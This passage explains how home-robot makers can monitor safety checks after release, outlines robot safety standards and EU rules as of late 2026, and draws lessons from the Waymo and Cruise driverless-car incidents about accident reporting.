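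Some evidence can come only after release, when the robots are working in many different homes. False acceptances are hard to find in a robot's own logs because the check recorded each one as safe, so manufacturers need other sources, such as owners' reports and sensor readings that show a mug suddenly getting lighter.

Refusals are easier to count, and a large fleet can reveal small changes in them. If one robot averages 20 false refusals a day, the count will typically vary by four or five, so nobody would notice an increase to 21. A fleet of 500 such robots has about 10,000 a day, and if the refusals are independent, the total will typically vary by only about 100. The same 5% increase would add 500 refusals and be obvious that day. A sudden fall deserves as much attention, because it might mean an update has stopped the cameras from detecting children.

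This kind of monitoring could also catch a slow decline in detection accuracy, like the one in Negri's warehouse analysis. It works only if somebody has decided in advance how to respond to the results. A manufacturer might commit to stopping all hot-drink deliveries after one scald and to installing each update in a few homes first. Monitoring also intrudes on residents' privacy, since the most useful evidence after an accident may be video of their living room.

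### Standards, law and incidents in late 2026

In December 2026, most of the detailed rules for robots near people still apply to workplaces. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and their installations. The closest standard for a tea robot is ISO 13482, from 2014, which covers personal care robots. According to Tsai and colleagues, it addresses harm to people and, where relevant, to domestic animals and property, under intended or reasonably foreseeable use. ISO has been revising it to cover service robots more generally. ISO 25785-1, planned for 2028, is for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance, such as humanoids. ISO and the IEC, another standards body, have also been developing TS 22440, on using AI in functions that people's safety depends on.

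The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an outside body to assess certain safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A spill filter that kept learning in the home could fall under this rule, while a fixed braking-distance formula would not. It is less clear how the rule treats a network that stops learning before the robot goes on sale. The regulation also excludes many electrical household appliances, so the maker of a home robot first has to establish whether it applies. A new EU directive on product liability covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software as a product.

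Accidents with driverless cars are better documented than those with home robots, and one from 2026 closely resembles the tea robot's hardest problem. On 23 January, near a school in Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said that its car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the collision. It also said that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time. Even if the car braked perfectly after detecting the child, it might have been going too fast before then.

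A company's account of an accident can also leave out something important. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car knocked her into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty because its initial reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. To check a home robot maker's account of an accident, investigators would need the sensor readings, the planner's proposed actions and the results of the safety checks from before and after the accident.
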